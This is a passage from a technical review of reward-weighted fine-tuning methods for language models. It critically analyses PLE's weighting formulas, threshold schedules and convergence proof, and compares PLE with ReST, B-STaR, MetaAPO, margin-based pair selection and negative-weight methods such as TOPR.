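w_guided = 2σ(Δ) − 1 = (exp(Δ) − 1) / (exp(Δ) + 1) = tanh(Δ/2)

w_plain = 2(1 − σ(Δ)) − 1 = −tanh(Δ/2)

The old weights summed to 1, so the new ones sum to 2 − 2, or zero. Each new weight is a response's chance of being preferred minus its chance of losing. For Δ = 0.1, the weights are +0.05 and −0.05, and the positive one is 52.5% minus 47.5%. The weights no longer form a label distribution and look more like graded versions of the +1 and −1 labels in the 2017 classification experiments.

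The table shows both versions with the threshold at 0.2, its initial value in the October experiments. Each cell lists the weight of the plain response, then the weight of the guided one. For the ranking loss, the weights are −1 and +1.

| Guided minus plain score (Δ) | Loss | August weights | October weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | ranking | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 0.1 | weighted | 0.475, 0.525 | −0.05, +0.05 |
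| 0 | weighted | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |
| −0.5 | weighted | 0.62, 0.38 | +0.24, −0.24 |
| −3.0 | weighted | 0.95, 0.05 | +0.91, −0.91 |

The change alters what "using all responses" means. The August formula trains the model to imitate both of two similarly good responses, with slightly more weight on the better one. The October formula trains it to imitate only the better one and move away from the other, even if the other is almost as good. If their scores are equal, the model learns nothing from either response, even when both are excellent.

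Under the August formula, the principles still affect training when the scores are equal. If every response had the same score and the loss used log-probabilities, training on the plain responses would not move the model in any direction on average, because they are the model's own samples. The guided responses come from a different distribution, so training on them would keep moving the model towards its behaviour under the principles. The October formula removes this effect for pairs with equal scores.

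PLE appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. In the abstract of the first preprint, Liu and colleagues promised a framework that uses all the generated data. In the conference abstract, they instead emphasised adapting the training to the changing quality of that data, and criticised earlier methods for treating generation and training as separate, static processes.

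### How close the October version is to reinforcement learning

Putting the October weights into the weighted loss gives

L_weighted = tanh(Δ/2) · [π(y_plain|x) − π(y_guided|x)]

The expression in brackets is the ranking loss, so the October version has only one loss. Its coefficient depends on the threshold: it is 1 if the guided response's reward is higher by more than τ, and tanh(Δ/2) otherwise. With τ at 0.2, the coefficient jumps from 0.10 at a gap of exactly 0.2 to 1 at a gap of 0.21, so a tiny change in the reward can make a pair count ten times as much. The August version changes more sharply at the same point, because the plain response's weight switches from +0.45 to −1.

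For small gaps, tanh(Δ/2) is almost exactly Δ/2, which is the guided response's reward minus the pair's average reward. At Δ = 0.1, both are about 0.05. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, would use nearly the same weights if its baseline were the pair's average. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which with only two responses gives +1 and −1 however small the gap. PLE's weights resemble those of REINFORCE below the threshold and those of GRPO above it.

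The resemblance to reinforcement learning is partial. It holds only if the loss uses log-probabilities, and half the responses come from a prompt that includes the principles, so they are not samples from the policy being trained. But a method that subtracts the average reward and lowers the probability of the worse response is much closer to reinforcement learning than SFT on selected answers is.

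### When the guided response is worse

The threshold test checks whether the guided response is much better than the plain one, but not whether it is much worse. For instance, if the principles lead the model to refuse a harmless question, the guided response might score −1.0 and the plain one 2.0. Δ is then −3.0, which is below any positive threshold, so PLE treats the two responses as similar in quality.

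The weights limit the harm from this misclassification. In the August version, the bad response gets a weight of only 0.05, though training still raises its probability a little. In the October version, it gets a weight of −0.91, and training treats the pair almost like a ranking pair in reverse. The October formula handles this case better, even though the case doesn't fit the description of the branch.

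A more serious consequence is a bias towards the guided responses. In the October version, a response that wins by 0.3 has a coefficient of 1 if it is guided and 0.15 if it is plain. Suppose the principles made no difference to quality, and noise in the reward model put the guided response half a point ahead in half the pairs and half a point behind in the rest. The guided responses would have weights of +1 and −0.24, an average of +0.38, so training would still favour them.

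This bias could be deliberate, since a developer who trusts the principles more than the reward model might want to favor them. The preprints do not make that argument, however. The simplest way to avoid the bias would be to apply the ranking loss whenever either response's reward exceeds the other's by more than the threshold.

### Probabilities without logarithms

As printed, both of PLE's losses use the probability of a whole response, where SFT uses the logarithm of that probability. For a long response, the probability is tiny. If the tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.4, a 20-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ and a 100-token response about 10⁻⁴⁰. At 120 tokens, the probability is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic and rounds to zero. PLE's experiments allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

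The gradient shrinks in the same proportion. Optimizers such as Adam can scale up small gradients, but not a gradient of exactly zero. Response length would also affect the gradient far more than the reward does. With the same average token probability, the gradient's multiplier is almost a trillion times as large for a 20-token response as for a 50-token response, whereas the weights for A and D differ by a factor of only 20 in the August version.

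Raw probabilities would also change the effect of equal weights. Over a model's own samples, the average gradient would no longer be zero but half the gradient of

Σ_y π(y|x)²

This sum is largest when the model always gives the same response. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, equal weights would push it towards the first answer, whichever was better. Under the August formula, plain responses would therefore make the model less varied even when the reward model had no preference.

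The experiments probably did not use the losses exactly as printed, because training clearly changed the model. In the same preprints, the loss for the initial SFT stage uses log-probabilities, so the missing logarithm may be a mistake or shorthand. The code may also have averaged over tokens.

The choice affects stability as well as scale. The ranking loss cannot fall below −1 with raw probabilities, but with logarithms it has no lower limit, because training can keep reducing it by making the plain response less likely. DPO's loss contains a similar difference of log-probabilities, but puts it inside a function that flattens out once the gap is large. PLE has no such function, so a version with logarithms would need a small learning rate or a short run to keep the model from drifting.

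### The experiment

Liu and colleagues tested PLE on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model with HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset used in the RAFT experiments. The dataset has 161,000 training examples and 8,550 test examples. They trained every method with LoRA on eight Huawei accelerators and left out prompts longer than 256 tokens. RAFT chose the best of four responses per prompt. The baselines used the default settings of two public code libraries, and the team says other settings made no significant difference.

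The reward below is the reward model's average score for answers to the test prompts. (The paper calls this "Reward Margin", but it isn't a difference between two scores.) Perplexity is measured on the whole test set. The last column uses PLE's lead in average reward and the Bradley–Terry formula to roughly estimate the chance that a labeler would prefer PLE's answer.

| Method | Reward | Perplexity | Implied preference for PLE |
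|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.80 | 14.36 | 74% |
| SFT | −1.34 | 8.42 | 64% |
| PPO | −0.87 | 16.35 | 53% |
| DPO | −0.96 | 15.59 | 55% |
| RAFT | −0.82 | 8.52 | 52% |
| PLE | −0.75 | 8.45 | – |

PLE has the highest reward, and its perplexity is almost the same as after SFT. Its reward is substantially higher than SFT's and 0.07 higher than RAFT's. On this conversion, a gain of 0.07 corresponds to winning about 52 comparisons in 100.

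The preprint doesn't give enough clear detail to judge whether even that lead is reliable. The October version gives the number of test prompts as 1,024 in one paragraph and 2,048 in another. If individual rewards had a standard deviation of 1 and the two sets of answers were independent, PLE's lead over RAFT would be about 1.6 standard errors with the smaller number and 2.2 with the larger. Both methods were tested on the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would have been more precise. Neither calculation allows for variation between training runs, which could easily be as large as the 0.07 lead, and the preprint reports no repeated runs.

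The two versions also report the same numbers, although they give different formulas for the weights. Either the October version corrects the formula for the method the team had already run, or the team changed the method without updating the results. The table therefore can't show whether positive weights or weights that sum to zero work better, and it is unclear which kind produced the reward of −0.75.

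The PPO and DPO results look odd because both methods normally start from the SFT model, which had a perplexity of 8.42, yet both ended with a higher perplexity than the base model. PPO raised perplexity over SFT by 94% here, compared with 10% to 18% in the original RAFT experiments. The runs may have started from the base model, or drifted far enough to undo most of what SFT had taught. Either way, they are weak baselines, and RAFT is the more informative comparison.

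The main measure is also weak because it uses reward-model scores, and PLE trains on such scores too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) later warned in *VRM* that reward models can pick up spurious correlations instead of real human preferences.

The October version adds a test that does not depend on the reward model. The team drew 50 prompts at random and compared PLE's answers with those of each baseline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. PLE won if Claude preferred its answer both times and tied if Claude preferred it only once. Five people judged the same answers. PLE won more often than it lost against every baseline, according to both Claude and the human judges.

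With only 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Even with no ties, PLE would need to win at least 33 of the 50 comparisons for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A test of this size could not detect the two-point advantage over RAFT that the rewards imply. The results are consistent with the reward scores, but they add little to the case for PLE over RAFT.

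Two other pieces of evidence concern PLE alone. During training, the average scores of both the plain and the guided responses rose, and the gap between them narrowed. Context distillation should have this effect, since the model is learning to do without the principles. In three published sample answers, the trained model refuses to help with fraud and a computer virus and gives sensible advice on managing time. The samples don't include baseline answers, so they don't show that PLE caused the refusals.

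### Principles or weights?

PLE differs from RAFT in at least two ways. It generates one response in each pair with written principles, and it trains on both responses. The preprint contains no ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time), so PLE's lead over RAFT could come from either difference. The principles alone might explain the lead, because they let PLE generate better responses than repeated sampling from the plain prompt does.

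Some simple experiments would separate the effect of the principles from that of the weights. Running PLE on two plain responses would test the weights alone, and giving RAFT one guided response among its four would test the principles without the weights. SFT on the guided responses alone would show how much plain context distillation achieves. Using equal weights in PLE's second branch would show whether the graded weights matter.

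The efficiency claim also lacks a direct test. PLE generated two responses per prompt and RAFT four, so PLE may have reached a slightly higher reward while generating half as many responses. But the results do not include training times or the total number of responses each method generated. The team also did not test PLE in medicine or chip design, the fields it had cited as short of data. PLE would face the same shortage there, because it needs demonstrations for SFT and human comparisons for the reward model.

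A later method that Liu, Xu and Geng helped to develop was tested in this way. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines pairs of responses from an existing preference dataset with pairs that the model generates during training. A small neural network gives each existing pair a weight w between 0 and 1, based on how strongly the current model already favours the preferred response. A low w makes the model more likely to generate eight new responses to that prompt, from which a reward model picks a good one and a bad one. The training loss is w times the DPO loss on the existing pair plus 1 − w times the DPO loss on the new pair.

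Every eight training steps, the trainer updates the small network to lower w where the current model agrees more with the new pairs than with the old ones, and to raise w in the opposite case. The two weights always sum to 1, as in the August version of PLE, but they apply to pairs instead of individual responses. Yang and colleagues also describe an extension to several goals, such as helpfulness and honesty, in which each goal gets a degree and the degrees sum to 1. This is closer to the original idea of label enhancement, because several labels describe one example.

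They called the method MetaAPO and tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. On AlpacaEval 2, it won 47.5% of comparisons with GPT-4o's answers, compared with 45.3% for PPO, and needed 58% as many newly generated and scored responses as standard online methods. The ablations changed the weights in several ways:

| Weights | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, %) | Arena-Hard (win rate, %) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
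| Learned during training | 47.48 | 43.9 | 7.56 |
| Learned in advance, then frozen | 45.01 | 39.9 | 7.22 |
| Set by a fixed formula | 43.07 | 38.3 | 7.06 |
| Equal (0.5 each) | 39.25 | 39.2 | 7.15 |

Learned weights did best on all three tests, and replacing them with equal weights lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by eight points. The fixed formula did better than equal weights on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly worse on the other two tests. The weights may not fully explain these differences, because the fixed formula also changed which prompts received new responses, while the run with equal weights kept the learned selection. PLE also uses a fixed formula, though one based on reward scores rather than the model's agreement with a dataset, so it may not share the benefit of learned weights.

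## How thresholds are chosen and changed during training

PLE uses a threshold to choose between its two losses and lowers that threshold during training. Filters use a threshold to decide which responses to keep, and some trainers raise it during training. A threshold can apply to a response's score, its rank among other responses, or the difference between two scores. The table applies one rule of each type to the four example responses, whose rewards are 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0, then applies the same rules again after the reward scale changes.

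| Rule | Original rewards | After adding 10 | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep scores above 0.8 | A, B | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| Keep the two highest scores | A, B | A, B | A, B |
| Keep pairs that differ by more than 0.8 | all except A–B | all except A–B | all six pairs |

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a fixed score threshold can happen to admit every response or none. A threshold on the difference between two responses' rewards avoids that problem but still depends on the scale, since doubling the rewards widens a gap of 0.5 to 1.0. Only a rule based on rank selects the same responses when the rewards are shifted or rescaled.

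Rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1 lets a trainer keep the same threshold when the reward scale changes. If the lowest reward in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, adding a constant to every reward or doubling every reward doesn't change the rescaled values. However, a single extreme reward can shift the others. The four responses rescale to 1, 0.83, 0.5 and 0, so a threshold of 0.7 keeps A and B. Adding a fifth response with a reward of −10 would change their values to 1, 0.96, 0.88 and 0.75, and all four would pass.

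Some methods combine several filtering rules. *Improving Tool Retrieval by Leveraging Large Language Models for Query Generation* (Kachuee, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model to write search queries that find the right software tools for a request. The method keeps the highest-scoring queries for each request, then removes any that fall below a minimum reward or outside a top percentile of the whole batch. A fixed minimum makes sense here because the reward measures how high the right tools appear in the search results, with 1 for a perfect list.

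As the model improves, more of its responses score above a fixed threshold, so the filter rejects fewer of them. A rank rule such as RAFT's always keeps the same number of responses, so its cutoff score rises without a schedule of increases.

### Raising the threshold: ReST

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, raised a score threshold on purpose. Their method, ReST, alternates between generating data and training on stricter and stricter subsets of it:

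1. In the Grow step, the model generates several outputs for each prompt. The trainer adds them to the original dataset, and a reward model scores everything.
2. In the Improve step, the trainer keeps the examples that score above the threshold and does SFT on them until the reward on held-out data stops rising.
3. The trainer raises the threshold, filters the same dataset again and continues training at a lower learning rate.
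4. After the last threshold, the updated model generates a new dataset.

The team rescaled rewards to between 0 and 1 and used thresholds from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. They checked that the average reward in every dataset was no higher than 0.7, so every threshold above 0 selected better-than-average examples. Generating responses takes the most compute, so they reused each dataset for several rounds of filtering.

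They tested ReST on machine translation, where good automatic scores already existed. The table gives average rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100, for German-to-English translation:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| SFT on the original data | 70.9 |
| ReST, one generated dataset, no filtering | 71.9 |
| ReST, one generated dataset, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two generated datasets, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
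| PPO | 71.6 |

Filtering added 5.9 points without generating any new responses. But each stricter filter also came with more training, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain a single strict threshold would have achieved. The PPO result looks weak, since PPO optimises this reward directly yet raised it by less than a point. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried several offline reinforcement-learning losses in the Improve step and found that plain SFT gave the highest rewards.

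Human raters preferred the translations from every version of ReST to those from SFT, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They rated training on one generated dataset best, although adding a second raised the reward further. A rising threshold selects more and more strongly for responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores too highly by mistake.

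*Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes ReST-EM, a simplified successor to ReST that uses a yes-or-no reward. Because every score is 0 or 1, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.99 would not change which responses are kept.

### What a strict threshold removes

A strict threshold leaves a small dataset. If 1% of responses pass, 16 million samples yield 160,000 examples. Language models quickly overfit small datasets, so Gulcehre and colleagues lower the learning rate at each step. They also keep the original examples in the training data to stop the model from drifting.

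As the threshold rises, the remaining examples also come from fewer prompts. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard question, a threshold of 0 keeps all four correct answers, including the only one for the hard question, which scored 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.45 removes the hard question from training, and raising it to 1.8 leaves only one answer to the easy question.

Even a lenient filter can reduce variety if the trainer applies it repeatedly. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B for nine rounds on its own correct solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Its accuracy with one attempt rose from 17.0% after SFT to 23.0%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 60.8% to 57.2%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve and slightly less likely to find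 a solution to the others, which leaves later rounds of filtering with less to choose from.

Kachuee and colleagues found that their model kept improving on the tools in its training data, but its performance on unfamiliar tools peaked after five rounds of filtering and then declined.

### Lowering the threshold: PLE

PLE sets a threshold on the reward gap between the guided response and the plain one, and lowers it during training. As the threshold falls, more pairs go to the ranking loss and fewer to the weighted loss, but none are discarded.

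Liu and colleagues give two versions of the schedule. The text of both preprints sets the threshold at step t to τ₀·α, where τ₀ is the initial threshold and α is a decay factor. The right-hand side does not contain t, so the threshold would drop once and then stay put. The algorithm in the August preprint has τ₀·αᵗ, which does keep falling, but the October version drops the exponent there too. With the October experiments' values of τ₀ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, the two formulas give:

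| Training step | τ₀·α | τ₀·αᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.070 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.024 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.001 |

The version with the exponent fits the description of a progressively falling threshold, but the threshold falls very fast. One pass over the 161,000 training examples in batches of 64 would take about 2,500 steps, and the threshold would be practically zero after the first 50. After that, PLE would apply the ranking loss whenever the guided response scored higher by any margin.

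Suppose the guided response scores 0.05 higher than the plain one, which corresponds to about a 51% chance that a labeler would prefer it. Under the August weights, training at first raises the probability of both responses almost equally. From step 14, and so for most of the run, the same gap exceeds the threshold, and training lowers the plain response's probability at full strength, as if the guided response were clearly better.

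The gap shrinks as the plain responses catch up with the guided ones, so a fixed threshold would send fewer pairs to the ranking loss. Lowering the threshold offsets this. For example, suppose the gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. If their average falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the share above a threshold of 0.2 falls from 66% to 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0 would bring the share back to 66%.

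The narrowing gap in Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that a falling threshold works better than a fixed one, though they take it as support for the schedule. One could also argue for raising the threshold, because as real differences shrink, noise in the reward model accounts for more of each gap, and a small lead becomes weaker evidence of quality. To keep the share of ranking pairs constant, a trainer could set the threshold at a fixed percentile of the current gaps, so that it falls as they shrink.

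### PLE's convergence theorem

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They say that with the falling threshold, PLE can converge to the optimal language model, which they define as the one with the highest expected reward. The October version contains a proof.

The proof concerns ranking mistakes, prompts where the model gives the plain response a higher probability than the guided one. It starts from a threshold high enough that the model makes no mistakes on prompts with gaps above it. Lowering the threshold slightly adds new prompts. An assumption guarantees that the model's probabilities for these prompts are close to optimal, so the model ranks their responses correctly too. The proof repeats this step until the threshold reaches a small number ε.

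Everything depends on that assumption. Write π* for the optimal model and m(x) for the share of ranking mistakes among prompts with a larger gap than x. For some constant k, the proof assumes

|π(y|x) − π*(y|x)| ≤ k·m(x) + ε/6

The assumption therefore implies that if there are no ranking mistakes, every probability is within ε/6 of its optimal value. This assumes most of what a convergence proof should establish, because a model can rank responses correctly while its probabilities are far from optimal. For example, a model that gives the guided response a probability of 0.02 and the plain one 0.01 ranks them correctly, but its error is 0.98 if the optimal model always gives the guided response.

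The next premise is that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the optimal model's probabilities equal them. The proof needs this to turn a gap in reward into a gap in probability. Rescaled to that range, the four example responses have rewards of 1, 0.83, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2.33 and so can't be probabilities. Dividing by the total would give the same result as weighting in proportion to reward, whereas a model with the highest expected reward would give A every time. The premise thus contradicts the definition of the optimal model that the theorem is about. (The average rewards in the experiments were also all negative.)

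The proof also uses a different schedule from the algorithm. It lowers the threshold in steps proportional to the guided response's reward minus the current threshold, so the steps get larger as the threshold falls. In the algorithm, the threshold is τ₀·αᵗ and the steps get smaller, from 0.02 at the first to about 0.008 at the tenth. The proof doesn't use PLE's losses or weights, so it would apply to any training method that satisfied the assumption.

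The conclusion would be weak even if all the premises held. It states that

P(|π(y|x) − π*(y|x)| > ε/2) ≤ 1 − c⋆ε

where c⋆ is the lowest density of reward gaps, meaning how thinly the prompts are spread at the sparsest point. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, c⋆ is 1. For ε = 0.1, the theorem then says that the model is off by more than 0.05 at most 90% of the time. For ε = 0.01, the limit is 99%. A smaller ε allows more failures, so the bound does not show convergence.

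This odd result comes from the last step of the proof. The earlier steps establish accuracy for prompts whose gap is above the final threshold, but the last step counts the prompts below it. Counting the prompts above it instead gives a failure rate of at most the share of prompts with a gap below ε. If gaps are evenly spread, that share is 10% for ε = 0.1 and 1% for ε = 0.01, which is the kind of bound a convergence theorem needs. The correction helps only if guided responses rarely score lower than plain ones, because every such pair also counts as a failure. It leaves the two false premises in place. The case for PLE's schedule therefore rests on experiments, and the published ones do not compare it with any other schedule.

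### Choosing the threshold from measurements: B-STaR

Zeng and colleagues choose the threshold based on measurements. Their method, B-STaR, adjusts both the threshold and the sampling temperature before each round of training. A higher temperature produces more varied responses but also more mistakes, and the threshold controls how many of those mistakes reach the training data.

To compare settings, they use a balance score for each question:

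min(n′/n*, 1) · n′/n

Here n is the number of responses that pass the filter, n′ is the number of different correct responses among them, and n* is a target number, which was six in the mathematics experiments. The first factor increases with the number of correct responses, up to the target, and the second is higher when fewer of the selected responses are wrong. Selecting two responses, both correct, scores 0.33. Selecting all 64 responses when 16 are correct scores 0.25, and selecting eight that include six different correct ones scores 0.75.

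Each round begins with a search for the best temperature and threshold on 600 training questions. The trainer computes the average balance score for temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2 and thresholds from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.1. It then generates 64 responses to every training question at the best temperature, filters them with the best threshold and trains for 500 steps. The search only works on questions with known answers, because the balance score counts correct responses.

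In the mathematics experiments, the reward was the sum of two parts, 1 for a correct final answer and a score between −1 and 1 from a process reward model, which judges the individual steps of a solution. The temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 in the fifth and mostly stayed there. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −0.1 in the other eight. In a finer search, the threshold fell from −0.02 to −0.15 and then rose to −0.06. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as filtering strictly while the model is weak and more loosely as it gets stronger.

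The formula suggests a narrower interpretation, that the threshold was lenient throughout and barely changed. A correct answer can't score below 0, so a threshold of 0 already admits nearly all correct answers, along with wrong ones whose steps look good. Lowering it to −0.1 adds only the correct answers with the lowest possible process score and some more wrong answers.

The ablations show what each adjustment contributed. The figures are percentages of correct answers with one attempt, for Mistral-7B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

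| Temperature | Threshold | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.0 | Fixed at 0 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Adjusted | Fixed at 0 | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | Adjusted | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Adjusted | Adjusted | 53.8 | 27.8 |
| Fixed at 1.1 | Fixed at −0.1 | 40.4 | 18.2 |

On GSM8K, adjusting the temperature accounted for most of the gain. On MATH, the two adjustments together added 4.6 points, more than the sum of their separate gains. The MATH test has 500 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about two points, and the separate gains there could be due to chance.

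The last row is the best evidence for changing the settings during training. That run used B-STaR's final temperature and threshold from the start and did worse than the default settings. A high temperature evidently harms a model that still makes many mistakes. B-STaR also outperformed every setting in a grid of other fixed settings. However, the grid didn't include a threshold of −0.1, so B-STaR's advantage could come from changing the threshold or simply from using −0.1.

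B-STaR also preserved variety in the model's responses. After training, the model solved 67.2% of MATH problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 62.6% for the same reward with fixed settings. The gains were smaller on the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, where B-STaR led the best alternative by 1.0 point on MATH and 1.4 on GSM8K. On programming and science questions, B-STaR used yes-or-no rewards and adjusted only the temperature. It still led by about two points on each, so its advantage does not always depend on adjusting the threshold.

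### Large or small gaps between paired responses

When training on pairs of responses, researchers have to decide which reward gaps are most useful. A large gap suggests that the label is reliable, but the model may already favor the better response. A pair with a small gap may teach the model a finer distinction, or the gap may be noise.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, separate two gaps that this question mixes together. The explicit margin is the difference between the reward model's scores. The implicit margin is the difference between the language model's own preferences for the two responses, which they calculate from the average log-probability per token, multiplied by a coefficient β. Earlier work had found that pairs with large explicit margins or small implicit margins made better training data, but the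 two criteria often disagree about the same pair. Huang and colleagues combine them in one measure, alignment potential:

explicit margin − implicit margin

Among the example responses, the explicit margin is 3.0 between A and D and 0.5 between A and B. If the language model's implicit margins are 2.8 and 0.1, the alignment potentials are 0.2 for A–D and 0.4 for A–B. A–B is then the more useful pair despite its smaller reward gap, because the model has already learned most of the difference between A and D.

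They tested the measure on two existing datasets of about 60,000 pairs, one for Llama-3-8B and one for Gemma-2-9B. Each selection rule picked 40% of the pairs, and the models trained on them with SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. All three measures did better than random selection, and alignment potential did best. It beat random selection by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

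Both margins in the formula are absolute values, which gives some protection against reward-model errors. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. With signed margins, the pair would get 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would rank among the most valuable. With absolute values, it gets 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. However, the measure also gives low values to pairs where the language model is confidently wrong and has the most to learn.

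A large explicit margin does not always mean that a preference label is reliable. *Less is More* (2025) found that pairs with the widest margins under one reward model could be ambiguous under another with similar benchmark accuracy, and that explicit and implicit margins were only weakly correlated. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 10,000 pairs plus 10,000 extra ones. The win rate on Arena-Hard was 31.4% when the extra pairs were chosen for their large explicit margins, 35.4% when they were chosen by alignment potential, and 35.0% when they were unselected pairs from an existing set of prompts. With SimPO, the large-margin pairs did better than the unselected ones, at 32.6% against 28.5%, so the best rule may depend on the loss.

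Alignment potential also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling the rewards doubles the explicit margin but does not change the implicit margin, so the trainer has to tune β for each reward model. If β is very small, the ranking of pairs depends only on the explicit margin, and if β is very large, it depends only on the implicit margin.

These results give some reason to doubt PLE's falling threshold, which assigns full weight to ever smaller explicit gaps without checking what the model has already learned. The comparison is indirect because PLE pairs guided responses with plain ones. Computing the implicit margin would take little extra work, since PLE's losses already use the model's probabilities for both responses.

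## What low-scoring responses contribute

A trainer can discard a poor response, give it a small positive weight, lower its probability, or train on it with a label that marks it as poor. The table applies each option to the four example responses. The small positive weights are exponential weights with β = 1, and the negative weights come from subtracting the average reward of 0.75 from each reward.

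| Use of poor responses | A (2.0) | B (1.5) | C (0.5) | D (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small positive weight | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Push down | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| Label with its score | 1, as "score 2.0" | 1, as "score 1.5" | 1, as "score 0.5" | 1, as "score −1.0" |

Discarding D makes it slightly less likely, because A's probability rises and the probabilities must sum to one. But this treats D the same as C and every response the model did not sample. The other three options are meant to use the fact that D is worse.

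### Does a small positive weight teach bad answers?

One objection to giving D a weight of 0.03 is that the model still learns to imitate a bad answer, only more slowly. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LIRE*, make this criticism of basic policy-gradient training, which they say encourages every sample in proportion to its reward.

Only the relative weights of responses matter, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. A language model gives each response a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose A, B, C and D are the only possible responses, each starts with a probability of ¼, and their weights are 0.53, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.03, which add up to one. A training step moves each logit in proportion to the response's weight minus its current probability, which is +0.28 for A, +0.07 for B, −0.13 for C and −0.22 for D. D becomes less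 likely even though its weight is positive, and it keeps falling until it reaches 3%. Du and colleagues show in an appendix that, in general, the best fit gives each response a probability proportional to its weight.

This reply assumes that D was already fairly likely. In practice, any particular long response has a tiny probability, and a model that trains many times on a small fixed dataset will raise D from almost nothing towards 3%. The reply still holds on average over a large number of the model's own samples. Equal weights would then produce no net change, so a below-average weight makes a response less likely. The reply fails when the bad responses come from another source. If D is a rejected answer from a human-written dataset, which the model would hardly ever have produced, any positive weight makes it more likely.

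### Why negative weights are dangerous

The loss on one response is −w · log π(y|x). With D's weight of −1.75, this becomes 1.75 · log π, which has no lower limit:

| Probability of D | Loss from D |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2.4 |
| 0.01 | −8.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | −40 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | −403 |

Making D a hundred million times rarer than 1 in 100 has no practical value, yet it lowers the loss by another 32. The downward push on D's logit also grows as D becomes rarer. It is proportional to 1.75 · (1 − π), which rises from 1.31 at the start to almost exactly 1.75 once D has practically vanished. For A, the push is proportional to 1.25 · (1 − π), which shrinks towards zero as A becomes certain. Training on old data can therefore end up mostly pushing down responses the model no longer gives. Because all responses share the same parameters, this can ruin the good ones too. Fresh sampling mostly prevents the problem,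 because a response that has become very unlikely is rarely sampled again.

A negative weight also doesn't specify which response should replace the bad one. Suppose a model gives D 40% of the time, another equally bad answer 50% of the time and A 10% of the time. If training removes D and leaves the ratio between the others unchanged, the other bad answer rises to 83% and A only to 17%. Gradient descent makes the split even more uneven, because it raises the logits of the remaining responses in proportion to their current probabilities.

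Including a good response in the same update helps. An appendix to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that a positively weighted response and a negatively weighted one push the logits of unsampled responses in opposite directions. If the weights sum to zero, as in the October version of PLE, the two effects cancel and the update mainly moves probability from the bad response to the good one. (This treats each response as having a logit of its own. In a real model, bad responses also share words and phrases with good ones.)

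### The case for positive weights only

Du and colleagues conclude that a method should never use negative weights. VAR's exponential weights are always positive, and the paper proves that the loss therefore cannot fall below zero, since log π is never positive and so −w · log π is never negative.

The theorem is also wrong that the loss reaches zero when the model always gives the response with the highest weight. Every other response would then have a probability of zero, and any of them with a positive weight would make the loss infinite. For the four example weights, the lowest possible loss is 1.05, which the model reaches by matching its probabilities to the weights. This agrees with the paper's appendix on relative weights. The argument depends only on the lower limit, which the mistake doesn't affect.

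The argument is less convincing as a criticism of DPO, which Du and colleagues include among the methods with an unbounded loss. A loss is unbounded when it gives a log-probability a negative weight that stays fixed, or at least never approaches zero. DPO's loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient on the rejected response shrinks as the margin grows. DPO can still make a rejected response far too unlikely, but not because its loss is unbounded.

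### Tapering the negative weights

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues keep the negative examples and make their weights fade. Their method, TOPR, gives a response with a positive reward the same treatment as reward-weighted SFT. A response with a negative reward gets the weight

r(x,y) · min(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), 1)

where π₀ is the model that generated it. The table follows D's weight as training makes it less likely. It treats D as a single token, because PPO clips each token separately, and uses PPO's usual ε of 0.2.

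| D's probability, relative to π₀ | No taper | PPO | TOPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | −1 | 0 | −0.01 |

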